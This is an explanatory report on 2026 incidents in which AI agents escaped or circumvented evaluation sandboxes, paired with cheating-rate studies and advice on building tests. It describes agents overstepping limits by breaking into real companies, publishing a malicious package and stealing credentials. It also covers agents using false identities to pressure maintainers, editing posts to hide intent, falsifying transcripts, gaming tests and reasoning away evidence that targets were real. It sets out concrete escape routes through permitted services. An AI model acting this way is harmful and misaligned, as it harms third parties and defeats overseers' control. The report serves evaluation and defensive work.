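Some OpenAI agents had permission to read the web but not to post on it. The Next Web's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting* describes how they found a public wiki that accepted new text through the kind of request normally used to read a page, and began leaving each other messages there. OpenAI confirmed this on September 5. The researchers who discovered it think these agents were probably a separate group from those that attacked Hugging Face.

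*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that agents had been getting round internet restrictions since at least March 6, 2026. The agents used a security service that visits web pages on a user's behalf and reports what it finds. The researchers also found three attempts to hack public data providers, including an Australian government website. They link at least some of the activity to OpenAI's agents.

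Some of this may not have happened during tests. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) think the agents were originally researching public health and other statistics, "possibly as part of an evaluation". Their evidence is public traces they collected in 48 hours. They found that agents had reached some websites' staging areas, where developers try out changes. They couldn't rule out access to sensitive data because some records had disappeared.

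A much smaller case has clearer evidence. In August 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect was preparing an experiment on monitoring agents and needed a task that no agent could complete. It put a code word in a public code repository, then gave agents a version from before the code word was added, with the later history deleted and web access turned off. Prime Intellect's *Uncovering a universal offline sandbox escape* reports that one run of GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, still submitted the correct code word.

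The agent had used the one connection the sandbox needed. A language model usually runs on its developer's servers, so the software inside an "offline" sandbox has to contact those servers for every step the agent takes. OpenAI's service can also search the web and open files at a given address. The agent used ordinary, authorised requests to have the service find and read the repository.

No one was harmed, since the repository was public and Prime Intellect found no sign that the agent had gone further. The company reported one success but did not say how many runs it made, so the success rate is unknown. It is also debatable whether the agent broke a rule. The published prompt instructed it to use the "contents and capabilities available in the task environment" and to keep investigating, but did not mention the web. But the same weakness existed in several widely used testing tools, including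 AISI's Inspect, whose developers have since released fixes.

### A limit that existed only in the prompt

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records for agents that had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports three incidents among 141,006 runs. A later Anthropic assessment adds a fourth, from January 2026. The four incidents span seven runs, because one happened in four runs of the same exercise.

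All seven were capture-the-flag exercises that an outside company, Irregular, had built. According to the prompts, the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online. The prompts also did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

Claude Opus 4.7 caused the incident with four runs. Its fictional target shared a name with a real company's website. When the model had trouble reaching the target, it found the real company online and broke in. It obtained login credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. According to the later assessment, it also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The model came to recognise in every run that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

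Claude Mythos 5 found instructions in its fictional environment for employees to install a package that did not exist. It decided to create the package with malicious code in it and publish it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Registering required an email address, and the email services it tried first required a phone number. After trying and failing to get money for a number, the model found a free email provider that PyPI accepted. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One of them belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The model collected that company's credentials and used them to enter its database.

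In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application. It stopped after it identified the application as unrelated to the exercise. But when Anthropic later re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack most of the time.

Less is public about the fourth incident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, found it could not, and then broke into outside systems. Anthropic's preliminary view is that the incident was no more severe than the others.

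In July, Anthropic regarded the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had received false information. It now also considers the models' behavior misaligned, because it found that they discounted strong evidence that the systems were real. METR is conducting an independent investigation.

The only limit on these models was an untrue sentence in the prompt, so they had no barrier to get past. In the a16z test, by contrast, the designers built a limit into the software, but they have not published any instruction telling the agent about it.

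### When the evaluator allows internet access

The incident at the AI Security Institute (AISI) is different because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. It wanted them to have what a human attacker would have, including online tools. AISI assumed, without saying so, that the agents would use the connection only for the exercise, but they also used it for other purposes.

AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, between July 25 and July 28, 2026, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

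Most of the actions were part of one agent's long effort to add malicious code to a public open-source project. The agent researched the volunteers who maintained the project, created several false identities, and used those identities to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

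AISI has found no evidence of lasting harm, but says harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, and only because somebody was careful. A mistake in its prompt led some agents to believe the exercise could not be solved within the rules. Other agents broke the rules even though they had the instructions they needed.

In this incident, nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) included an unsanctioned action, compared with one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with the other five models. The comparison is rough, because the figures come from one exercise with open internet access and some faulty prompts. The runs were also not fully independent, because agents in later runs could pick up what earlier ones had left behind.

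### How often agents cheat

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* measured how common such behaviour is by running agents many times on a fixed set of capture-the-flag tasks, which had a defined scope and explicit rules, and counting the runs in which they cheated. Cheating meant any forbidden or out-of-scope action taken as a shortcut to the goal, whether or not it worked. An AI monitor read the transcripts and may have missed some attempts, so AISI treats its rates as minimums.

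Every model that Britain's safety institute tested tried to cheat in some runs. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking a system that was not the target, and probing the testing software for the answer. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4, the model Park and Gleason used, tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs per model, so GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in about 67 of them.

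These are attempts, and AISI reviews transcripts by hand to keep successful cheating out of its published scores. Asking the models would have been less reliable, because when AISI questioned them afterwards, they called their cheating wrong less than half the time, and they had often written nothing about it in their reasoning. In the most striking case, a task was impossible to solve because it was misconfigured. The agent ran code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's testing infrastructure. It failed, but the same attempt might have worked against a less secure system.

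The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure cheating on ordinary tasks instead of hacking exercises. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and averages the share of runs in which the agent cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

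Gray Swan's definition covers more than getting round the limits of a test. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. This is a harmful shortcut, but the agent did not look up an answer or leave a sandbox. Cawley (2026) reports the results under the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Such shortcuts may be a warning about more serious settings, but a test made up of ordinary tasks can't establish that.

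A rate also depends on what the researcher divides by. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, July 2026) reports an audit of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without any instruction against cheating, the models passed in 41.5% of runs, but passed without cheating in only 26.1%. They therefore passed by cheating in 15.4% of all runs, or 37.1% of the passes. Kouremetis contrasts the 37.1% with an earlier US government review that found cheating in 0.3% of logs from a benchmark called Cybench. The 15.4% is a fairer comparison, because the government's percentage covers logs in general and not just successful ones. The gap is still very large, though some of it may come from the choice of models and how hard each team looked for cheating. NIST, the agency behind the government review, warns that its figures record what its tool detected and are not an "absolute claim about the behavior of any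 model".

| Study | What it counts | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Runs in which the agent cheated | Runs in 25 ordinary scenarios | 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| AISI, cheating study | Runs with an attempt to cheat, successful or not | 475 runs of GPT-5.4 on hacking tasks | 14.1% |
| Kouremetis | Passes that involved cheating | All passes by 22 models | 37.1% |
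| Kouremetis | Passes that involved cheating | All runs by 22 models | 15.4% |
| AISI, July incident | Runs with an unsanctioned action online | 43 runs of Mythos 5 on one exercise | 21% |

### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

Lists of incidents are growing quickly. METR had recorded 44 cases in which a leading company's agent did something its user did not want, escaped from a test or fabricated a result, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from users' public posts. Its compilers describe these as "Reports, not verified events".

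A list like this can show that agents get round the limits of tests, and sometimes how, but not how often, because nobody knows how many other runs took place without trouble. The number of reports would rise if people used agents more, even if each agent behaved as well as before. It also depends on whether companies look, since one that never searched its records would have nothing to report. Anthropic found its first three incidents in a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, and the fourth while gathering transcripts for METR.

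A rate can mean little even when the number of runs is known. Anthropic's first search found six runs in 141,006, or one in about 23,500. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and ended up with seven runs, or one in about 69 million. The rate appeared to fall almost 3,000-fold, though the models had not changed. The larger collection included much work unrelated to cybersecurity, in which an agent had no reason to attack anything. A more useful rate would count only runs in which an agent had a similar task and opportunity, but Anthropic has not published that number.

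Incidents also differ too much in size for a total to mean much. The attack on Hugging Face counts as one incident but involved about 700 agents, while Prime Intellect's case involved a single run that read a public file. Counting agents wouldn't help either, because most of the 700 joined after others had posted a working method on the message board, so they didn't make 700 separate decisions to attack a company.

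### Where the a16z case fits

The reset of Park and Gleason's node was tiny compared with the attack on Hugging Face. They report that one agent, working alone, changed the settings of a program on the test machine and then restored them. The records it obtained were public, and nobody outside the project lost anything. Park and Gleason described the reset twelve weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

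In all three tests, however, the agent could not go online itself, so it got a service it was allowed to use to fetch things for it. Park and Gleason's agent used a node that needed to fetch blockchain data, OpenAI's agents used a package store that needed to fetch software, and Prime Intellect's used a connection to the service that ran the model. OpenAI's agents had to discover unknown flaws to do this, while the agents in the other two tests used documented features.

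Removing the service is often impossible. Poolside ran into this problem when it tried to stop agents from copying solutions from GitHub, because parts of its test needed the site to install software. In Anthropic's incidents and the AISI incident, by contrast, the agents were already online, so they didn't need a service to reach the internet for them.

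## Why do agents do this, and does it count as cheating?

An agent that gets round the limits of a test is usually still trying to finish the test. Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned exercise in its four incidents, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass ExploitGym. Researchers offer overlapping explanations for why agents take routes that the designers never intended and sometimes expressly ruled out. For example, a habit from training may appear only when a task is blocked or the rules are vague.

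### What training rewards

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader often checks only the result, such as whether a piece of software passes its tests. When it does, an attempt that gets the right result by an unintended route earns the same score as an honest solution, and training makes that route more likely next time. Reward hacking can become a habit this way even if the model never planned it.

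OpenAI found examples when it reviewed the training of the models behind the Hugging Face attack. One agent had to recreate a software library that it couldn't see, though it could send inputs to the original and compare the outputs with its own. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the original, submitted an exact copy and earned a reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, found that its browser had administrator rights and used them to change the time, which also earned it a reward.

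The second agent was rewarded for searching its environment when the ordinary tools failed, and it didn't copy an answer. This is much closer to what Park and Gleason's agent did with its node. OpenAI reports that this kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model behind most of the attack.

If rewards were reinforcing the habit, one would expect a rise like that. But the model presumably also became more capable during training, and a more capable agent finds more weaknesses to use. OpenAI also picked this run because of what the model later did, so the run may not be typical.

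Anthropic has better evidence about the cause, from a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The company deliberately trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encourage reward hacking, and the variant attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs. None of the eight production models, including the ordinary Opus 4.8, did so. Heavy exposure to reward hacking can therefore produce this behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show how much exposure a normal training run involves.

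How training describes a shortcut also seems to matter. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* discusses an earlier Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave a model hints about how to hack its rewards and then trained it on real coding tasks. When the model learned to hack, it also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging research. If the training described the hacking as acceptable, the model still learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour did not appear.

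AISI similarly infers that cheating depends substantially on the details of training, and not just on ability. In its own tests, more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than weaker ones. All of this is indirect evidence about GPT-5.4, the model in the a16z test, because OpenAI's review covered other models.

Developers can't simply train the habit away because, as OpenAI points out, users sometimes want an agent to find a hidden shortcut. An agent that gave up whenever a tool failed would be of little use.

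### Tasks with no way through

In OpenAI's internal tests, 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym had never been solved by any model. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the flaw the agent has to use. The agent that started the main message board worked out that its assigned flaw could never expose the flag, because the program throws away the data involved, and then asked other agents for ideas. But it had spent hours examining the package store for ways to cheat before it reached that conclusion, so the impossibility of the task can't be the whole explanation.

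OpenAI had seen a simpler case in May. An agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access, which made the task unintentionally impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried to get online by attacking the package store, one of the few tools it had, but failed.

In three of Anthropic's four incidents, the agent also left the exercise after its proper route had failed:

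- The internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours.
- Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions attacking the right target without finding the flag.
- The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, then tried eight times to give up, but the command for doing so didn't work.

Claude Mythos 5 is the exception, because it had hardly had time to run out of other options. In a run of nearly 1,900 actions, it reached the real internet by its thirtieth and had settled on publishing a malicious package by about its seventieth.

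If agents take forbidden routes partly because they have no acceptable way to fail, offering one should help. Anthropic tested this by replaying the research model's run with an added instruction that let it end the task without penalty if the environment had broken. The model gave up within four turns every time when the replay started from the point where it found that its target was gone. It gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time when the replay started later, after it had begun reasoning about whether the internet around it was real.

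*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found the same effect in coding. The researchers took tasks from existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might say a function should return 4, while the test passes only if it returns 5. Agents were told to follow the instructions if the two conflicted, so they could pass only by cheating. On the harder set, drawn from SWE-bench, GPT-5 cheated in 54% of tasks. When it could instead flag the task for a human and stop, the rate fell to 9%. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%, but the option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

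The a16z agent's task was possible, since a thief had already done it. But the target had no published source code, and the agent was getting nowhere with the bytecode. That may be partly why it looked for a way round the test's limits, but a stuck agent doesn't always do this. The same agent got stuck in many of Park and Gleason's other cases, and in the failures they describe, it gave up.

One possible reason is that the agent was stuck in a different way. In those failures, it had wrongly decided that no profitable attack existed, so it had no reason to keep looking. With the bytecode contract, it lacked information and could try to get more. This is a guess from a few described cases, and Park and Gleason may not have noticed every reset.

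### Longer runs

OpenAI's models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task, and some had far larger reasoning budgets than the company's public products allow. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part in the message board when they were allowed more reasoning effort.

Part of the reason is that longer runs give agents more time to start probing their sandboxes. If each agent had a constant 1% chance per hour of starting, about 10% would have done so after ten hours and about 40% after fifty, without any agent becoming more reckless over time.

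Anthropic's experiments suggest that an agent's own recent work also makes it more likely to continue. Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's run from points near its harmful actions and inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when it had just read the message, 55% of the time after one turn of its own work, and 40% after three turns. Without the message, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied closely. Because the replays all started in the middle of an attack, they show how hard it is to stop an agent already on a forbidden route, but provide less evidence about why it took that route.

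In replays from the point where it had originally stopped, the research model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic doesn't know whether it would stop eventually if it kept going. Even at that low rate, it likely would if each decision were fairly independent of the last, but it might carry on indefinitely if its decisions were closely linked.

People also want agents to be persistent. Park and Gleason's agent succeeded more often when they lowered the profit target to $100 and it kept at its strategies for longer. They ran GPT-5.4 at its "Extra High" reasoning setting. If OpenAI's finding holds for that model, the setting that gave the agent its best chance of solving a case also made a workaround more likely.

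### What the instructions say

Claude Opus 4.7 had correctly identified the company it attacked as real, and Anthropic replayed the run to find out what would have stopped it. Adding an official record showing that the business was several years old made no difference. A banner on the company's system prohibiting access cut the share of replays in which the model did anything to the site from 69% to 23%, and in most of the remaining cases it only read data. A firm note from the user prohibiting access stopped the activity completely.

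The model assumed it had permission because it could reach the company from the exercise network. It questioned ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of replays. When Anthropic interrupted the run to ask whether it had authorisation, the model said yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted authorisation, the model conceded every time that it had no permission, so it could evidently work out the right answer when asked.

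Zhong and colleagues varied the prompt, but every version told agents not to modify the tests. The strictest also told them to stop and explain if a test contradicted the instructions, rather than fit their code to the test. This strictest prompt almost eliminated cheating by GPT-5 on short programming problems, but a similar prompt made only a modest difference on the larger SWE-bench projects.

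| Change | Agent | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt, short problems (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 92% cheated | 1% |
| Stricter prompt, larger projects (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 66% cheated | 54% |
| Stricter prompt, larger projects (Zhong and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% cheated | 50% |
| Banner refusing access (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% acted on the real site | 23% |
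| User's note prohibiting access (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% acted on the real site | 0% |

OpenAI reports the largest effect. After the Hugging Face attack, it built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside the scope of an ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the harness and instructions from OpenAI's products instead of the sparse set-up used for research. OpenAI changed both at once, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the instructions. OpenAI doesn't give the actual rates.

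Park and Gleason's agent ran in Codex, one of those products, without any customisation. OpenAI says Codex's built-in instructions encourage agents to stay within bounds. If the instructions already did so in the spring, they didn't prevent the reset. But changing a test node's settings is much milder than breaking into infrastructure, and an agent could easily classify it as within bounds.

Clear rules do not always stop agents from doing this. METR found that the ExploitGym prompts told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length and put enormous effort into getting round it. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

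The warning about failure may have led them to see the rule as part of the scoring, and so as another thing to get around. In any case, a missing rule explains Opus 4.7's conduct fairly well but hardly explains the Hugging Face attack.

### Reasoning that favours carrying on

In July, Anthropic largely took its models at their word. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that the internet around it was simulated, and Anthropic concluded that it had attacked real systems because it thought they were part of the exercise. The company has since revised that account and now says it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based only on what the model said.

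The new account is based on a closer reading of the models' written reasoning, tools that examine their internal activity, and resampling experiments. In these experiments, the researchers cut the transcript at a chosen point, changed what the model had just seen, ran the model from there many times, and counted how often it took the same kind of action. If the models had attacked because they believed they were in a simulation, evidence against the simulation should have made attacks rarer.

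When the model was about to commit to the malicious package, stronger signs of a real network raised the share of runs in which it wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. In some runs, the model wrote that the package registry looked real and that it was proceeding anyway.

Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the items to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly read only three items that way, about 1% of the total. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is already doing.

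That comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The prompt had told the original model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, so the model could reasonably take realistic details as part of the simulation. The separate copies did not see that context. The resampling experiments are better evidence because they kept the context and changed only the clues.

The model's answers to questions are harder to dismiss. When the model admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it took back the admission and insisted that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%. It was about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when Anthropic described its answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, but the rate was still only 27%.

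This doesn't mean that Mythos 5 secretly knew the truth and didn't care. When a line in its data stated flatly that a host was live on the public internet, it stopped trying to upload the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do it. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was aware of misleading anyone, and its tools for reading the model's internal activity turned up only weak signs of doubts it didn't express. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something.

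The cause is also uncertain. In about one in 4,000 training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless acts on the grounds that its environment was simulated, which it was. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in about 2–3% of training episodes but did not become more common as training went on, which is evidence against the idea that rewards were steadily reinforcing them.

Training can reduce the problem, though. Anthropic built some tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, and released the one without, partly because its employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now thinks leaving the tasks out was a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more tasks of this general kind averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best,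 compared with 4.1 for the released model.

### Judging the a16z agent

The question of whether Park and Gleason's agent cheated could mean three things, each with a different answer: whether its score is valid, whether it broke a rule, or whether it knew it was doing something wrong.

The score is not valid, because the test was meant to measure whether an agent could build an attack from what was available at the pinned block, and this agent built its attack after studying the real one. The agent's intentions make no difference. The score would be just as invalid if a fault in the node had exposed the later blocks without the agent asking for them. Turning a recorded attack into a working script takes some skill, but not the skill the researchers wanted to measure.

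It is less clear whether the agent broke a rule, and it has a reasonable defence. Park and Gleason gave it access to the node and tools that could send administrative requests, and they have published no instruction against using them. They asked for a working proof of concept, and the agent produced one. They also reworded some of their instructions to describe the job as "vulnerability reproduction", because the agent had been refusing to write exploits. If the agent had that wording in this run, it would have been natural to start by looking up the original attack, as security researchers normally do when they reproduce an old one.

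On the other hand, the agent knew which block it was supposed to work from. It also tried to contact the provider with an access key that nobody had given it for that purpose, and it turned to the reset only after the firewall blocked the connection. By then, most people in its position would have suspected that they weren't supposed to have outside data.

But a blocked connection is a poor way to communicate a rule, because it comes without a reason and can look like a network fault. Programmers routinely try another route when a connection fails, and they want their agents to do the same. Opus 4.7 responded to a banner that explicitly refused access, a much clearer signal than the a16z agent is known to have received.

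On the published evidence, the agent got past a limit that its designers intended, but nobody has shown that it broke a rule they had given it. Under AISI's definition, which doesn't require intent to deceive, the reset would count as cheating if the task put later blocks out of scope, but we would need the full prompt to know whether it did. The reset looks worse than the agent's use of Etherscan in the first run, which Park and Gleason called cheating, because in that run the agent hadn't been blocked before it looked up the answer.

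The agent's return to the original block is weak evidence of concealment, because the script had to work there. Park and Gleason report no attempt to alter the record of the run, whereas some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack experimented with falsifying their transcripts. Park and Gleason don't say whether the agent mentioned the reset when it handed in its script. If it did, it would be hard to argue that it was hiding the reset, but an omission would prove little, since an agent may leave many steps out of a summary.

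The agent's reasoning might not settle the matter even if Park and Gleason published everything they have. AISI found that models often wrote nothing about their cheating while doing it. It had to leave GPT-5.4 out of that analysis because it lacked full access to the model's reasoning. Park and Gleason used an off-the-shelf product, so they probably lacked full access too. Questioning the agent afterwards would be no more reliable. Models in AISI's tests often described forbidden actions as allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules.

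A difficult target and an unstated rule are enough to explain the reset without supposing that the agent meant to deceive anyone. Park and Gleason could check this with Anthropic's method. If they kept the transcript, they could replay the run from just after the firewall's refusal, adding a line that said blocks after the pinned one were off limits. If the agent then went back to the bytecode, it probably hadn't understood the limit the first time. If it reset the node anyway, the missing rule would be a weak excuse. A second set of replays could let the agent report that it was stuck and stop, to see how often it did so.

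## How should a test environment be built and checked?

Park and Gleason repaired their test twice, each time after an agent had found the gap. Evaluators who want to find gaps before an agent does can use several protections. The organisations involved in the incidents of summer 2026 have since published the protections they now use. Each has drawbacks, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

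### Keeping the answer out of reach

The surest protection is an environment that contains no later data and gives the agent no way to reach any. In a coding test, the evaluator can delete the project's later history and cut off internet access. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, decided to run its coding tests fully offline. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from December 2025, also recommends removing any files that give away the solution. Coding scores dropped after evaluators did this, which is good evidence that it works.

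A forked chain makes this harder, because the node loads data as the agent needs it. An evaluator could run the real attack in advance, save all the data it touches and then disconnect the node. But the agent would then find only the contracts that the thief had used, which is a large hint. Saving a much wider selection would weaken the hint but require more storage and preparation.

Another option is a filter between the node and its provider that rejects any request for data after the pinned block. If the firewall lets the node contact only this filter, the node can't load a later block even if an agent changes the node's settings. Park and Gleason put their proxy between the agent and the node instead. The provider-side filter would take some work to build, since it has to parse blockchain requests and not just check network addresses.

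OpenAI's repairs in early July show the risk of concentrating on known routes, which an allow-list is meant to avoid. After agents took over its package store, OpenAI removed a login that many agents shared, blocked the routes they had exploited and restricted the types of request they could send. A day after the tests restarted, agents were back online through a different flaw. OpenAI later removed the store from that environment altogether. An allow-list might also have failed if it had let agents keep installing packages from a store with unknown flaws.

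An allowlist that is too short blocks legitimate work. In CAISI's tests, agents used the internet most often to install software packages. In hacking exercises, they also consulted documentation and a public database of factored numbers. CAISI therefore decided to allow package installation and selected websites in those exercises.

### Keys and layers

An agent can't misuse a key it never sees, even if the firewall fails. When AISI tested what OpenClaw could learn about its surroundings, it gave the agent dummy keys and put a proxy between the agent and the language models. AISI's testing software, Inspect, also runs outside the sandbox and sends commands in, so its keys can stay outside.

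OpenAI's shared login shows why keys should be kept out of the sandbox. Agents needed the login to install packages, but they also used it to build their first message board, without exploiting any flaw. Later it helped them gain administrator access. Keeping keys out of the sandbox adds little work beyond maintaining an extra program. But it would not have prevented the a16z reset, which needed no key.

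Adding independent layers costs more. If two barriers each fail in one run in 100, and the failures are unrelated, both fail in only one run in 10,000. But if the same weakness opens both, the second barrier adds no protection against it. At OpenAI, the network controls stopped an agent that had taken over the machine around its sandbox, but the package store offered a way past them. OpenAI now plans to prevent supporting services from providing "a less-protected route" around the other barriers.

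The firewall and the pinned block in the a16z test were not two layers in this sense, because they protected against different things.

### Testing the limits before the run

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside evaluators to verify a sandbox's configuration before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model under test look for weaknesses, first by analysing the configuration and then by trying to escape. The model must stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise closely, with the internet disconnected and ideally a second sandbox around the first.

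Part of this check is simple for a forked chain. Before the run, the evaluator can query every service the agent will use for a record from after the pinned block, and confirm that each one rejects the request. This would have exposed the Etherscan leak, but it would have exposed the node's weakness only if the evaluator had also tried administrative requests. That is a reason to let an agent do some of the probing.

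An agent may be able to escape a test environment even if every attempt during testing fails. Suppose it tries n times, with the same chance p of succeeding each time. The probability that every attempt fails is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. So after 300 failed attempts, the escape rate could still be about 1%, which would mean about ten escapes in an evaluation of 1,000 runs. Anthropic recommends long testing beforehand for a similar reason, since an evaluation may consist of hundreds or thousands of runs.

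Even thorough testing can miss a flaw nobody knows about. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before the July attack. It now wants its own models to test the barriers continuously, partly because someone may open a gap by changing an apparently unrelated system.

Mistakes in setting up a test environment may be a more common problem than models breaking out of it. Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had used various misconfigurations, though none of these led to a break-in elsewhere.

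### Tasks that nobody can solve

Because blocked agents are more likely to look for forbidden routes, Anthropic also tells evaluators to confirm that every task is solvable in principle. AISI is adding similar checks. Broken tasks are common enough to justify these checks. During a month-long freeze on changes to its training tasks in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as being broken, misconfigured or open to reward hacking.

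It is hard to tell an impossible task from a very hard one. Some of the ExploitGym tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved may have solutions, and an evaluator who deleted every unsolved task would lose those most likely to show that a new model had surpassed earlier ones. It seems better to repair or remove tasks that are known to be broken, mark the doubtful ones, and let agents report that they are stuck. The experiments on giving agents an acceptable way to stop are fairly strong evidence for allowing such reports.

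An agent that has an exit may use it on a task it could have solved. Park and Gleason's agent already gave up on attacks that would have worked, and an easier exit might have lowered its score further. Evaluators also have to check that the exit works. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but Anthropic had misconfigured the command for doing so.

### Stating the rules

Anthropic now wants every prompt to name the permitted targets, actions and network connections. It also wants boundaries phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the network, but the claim becomes false, and a model that believes the claim has a reason to think the real internet is part of the exercise.

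Rules can also be too strict. In CVE-Bench, a test in which agents attack software with a published vulnerability, CAISI originally told agents to use only the information and files provided. But human researchers often download a program's source code to study it, and CAISI thought agents should be able to do so too. Its new rule allows this but forbids looking up detailed analyses of the vulnerability or code that exploits it.

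CAISI also added a rule that agents must use the vulnerability named in the task. On its internal version of the test, agents had sometimes crashed the target by a generic method instead. NIST reports that this produced a false success in at least 4.8% of the logs.

Stating a rule takes almost no effort, but it changes what a test measures. An evaluator who forbids the use of later blocks can no longer learn whether an agent would have respected the limit without being told. That matters little in a test of how well agents build exploits. The bigger problem is that agents sometimes ignore clear rules, as they did in ExploitGym, so a rule in the prompt can't replace a technical barrier.

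Clear rules also help whoever checks the results afterwards. When CAISI rewrote its prompts, its automated reviewers raised fewer false alarms.

### Reading successes as well as failures

Successful runs need at least as much attention as failed ones, which evaluators naturally investigate because a failure may mean that part of the test is broken. Park and Gleason found the Etherscan leak only when they examined runs that had apparently gone well.

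Reading every transcript takes too long in a large test, so CAISI uses AI reviewers to find the ones that people should examine. Each reviewer receives the transcript, the score and the intended solution. It reports any suspected cheating, with a confidence from 1 to 10 and the numbers of the relevant messages. The system combines the judgments of several reviewers. CAISI began with reviewers that flagged too much, because people could discard false alarms but would never see the cases a reviewer had missed.

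Giving the reviewers the intended solution made them much more reliable. However, evaluators then have to store a copy of the solution, protect it from agents, and keep it out of future training data.

AISI says that checking for cheating slows its work, but reading every transcript should be manageable for a test with 20 cases. The review should include failed runs too, because they can reveal broken tasks and unsuccessful attempts to get round the test's limits. The a16z agent's blocked attempt to connect to the provider would have been a useful warning even if the agent had got no further.

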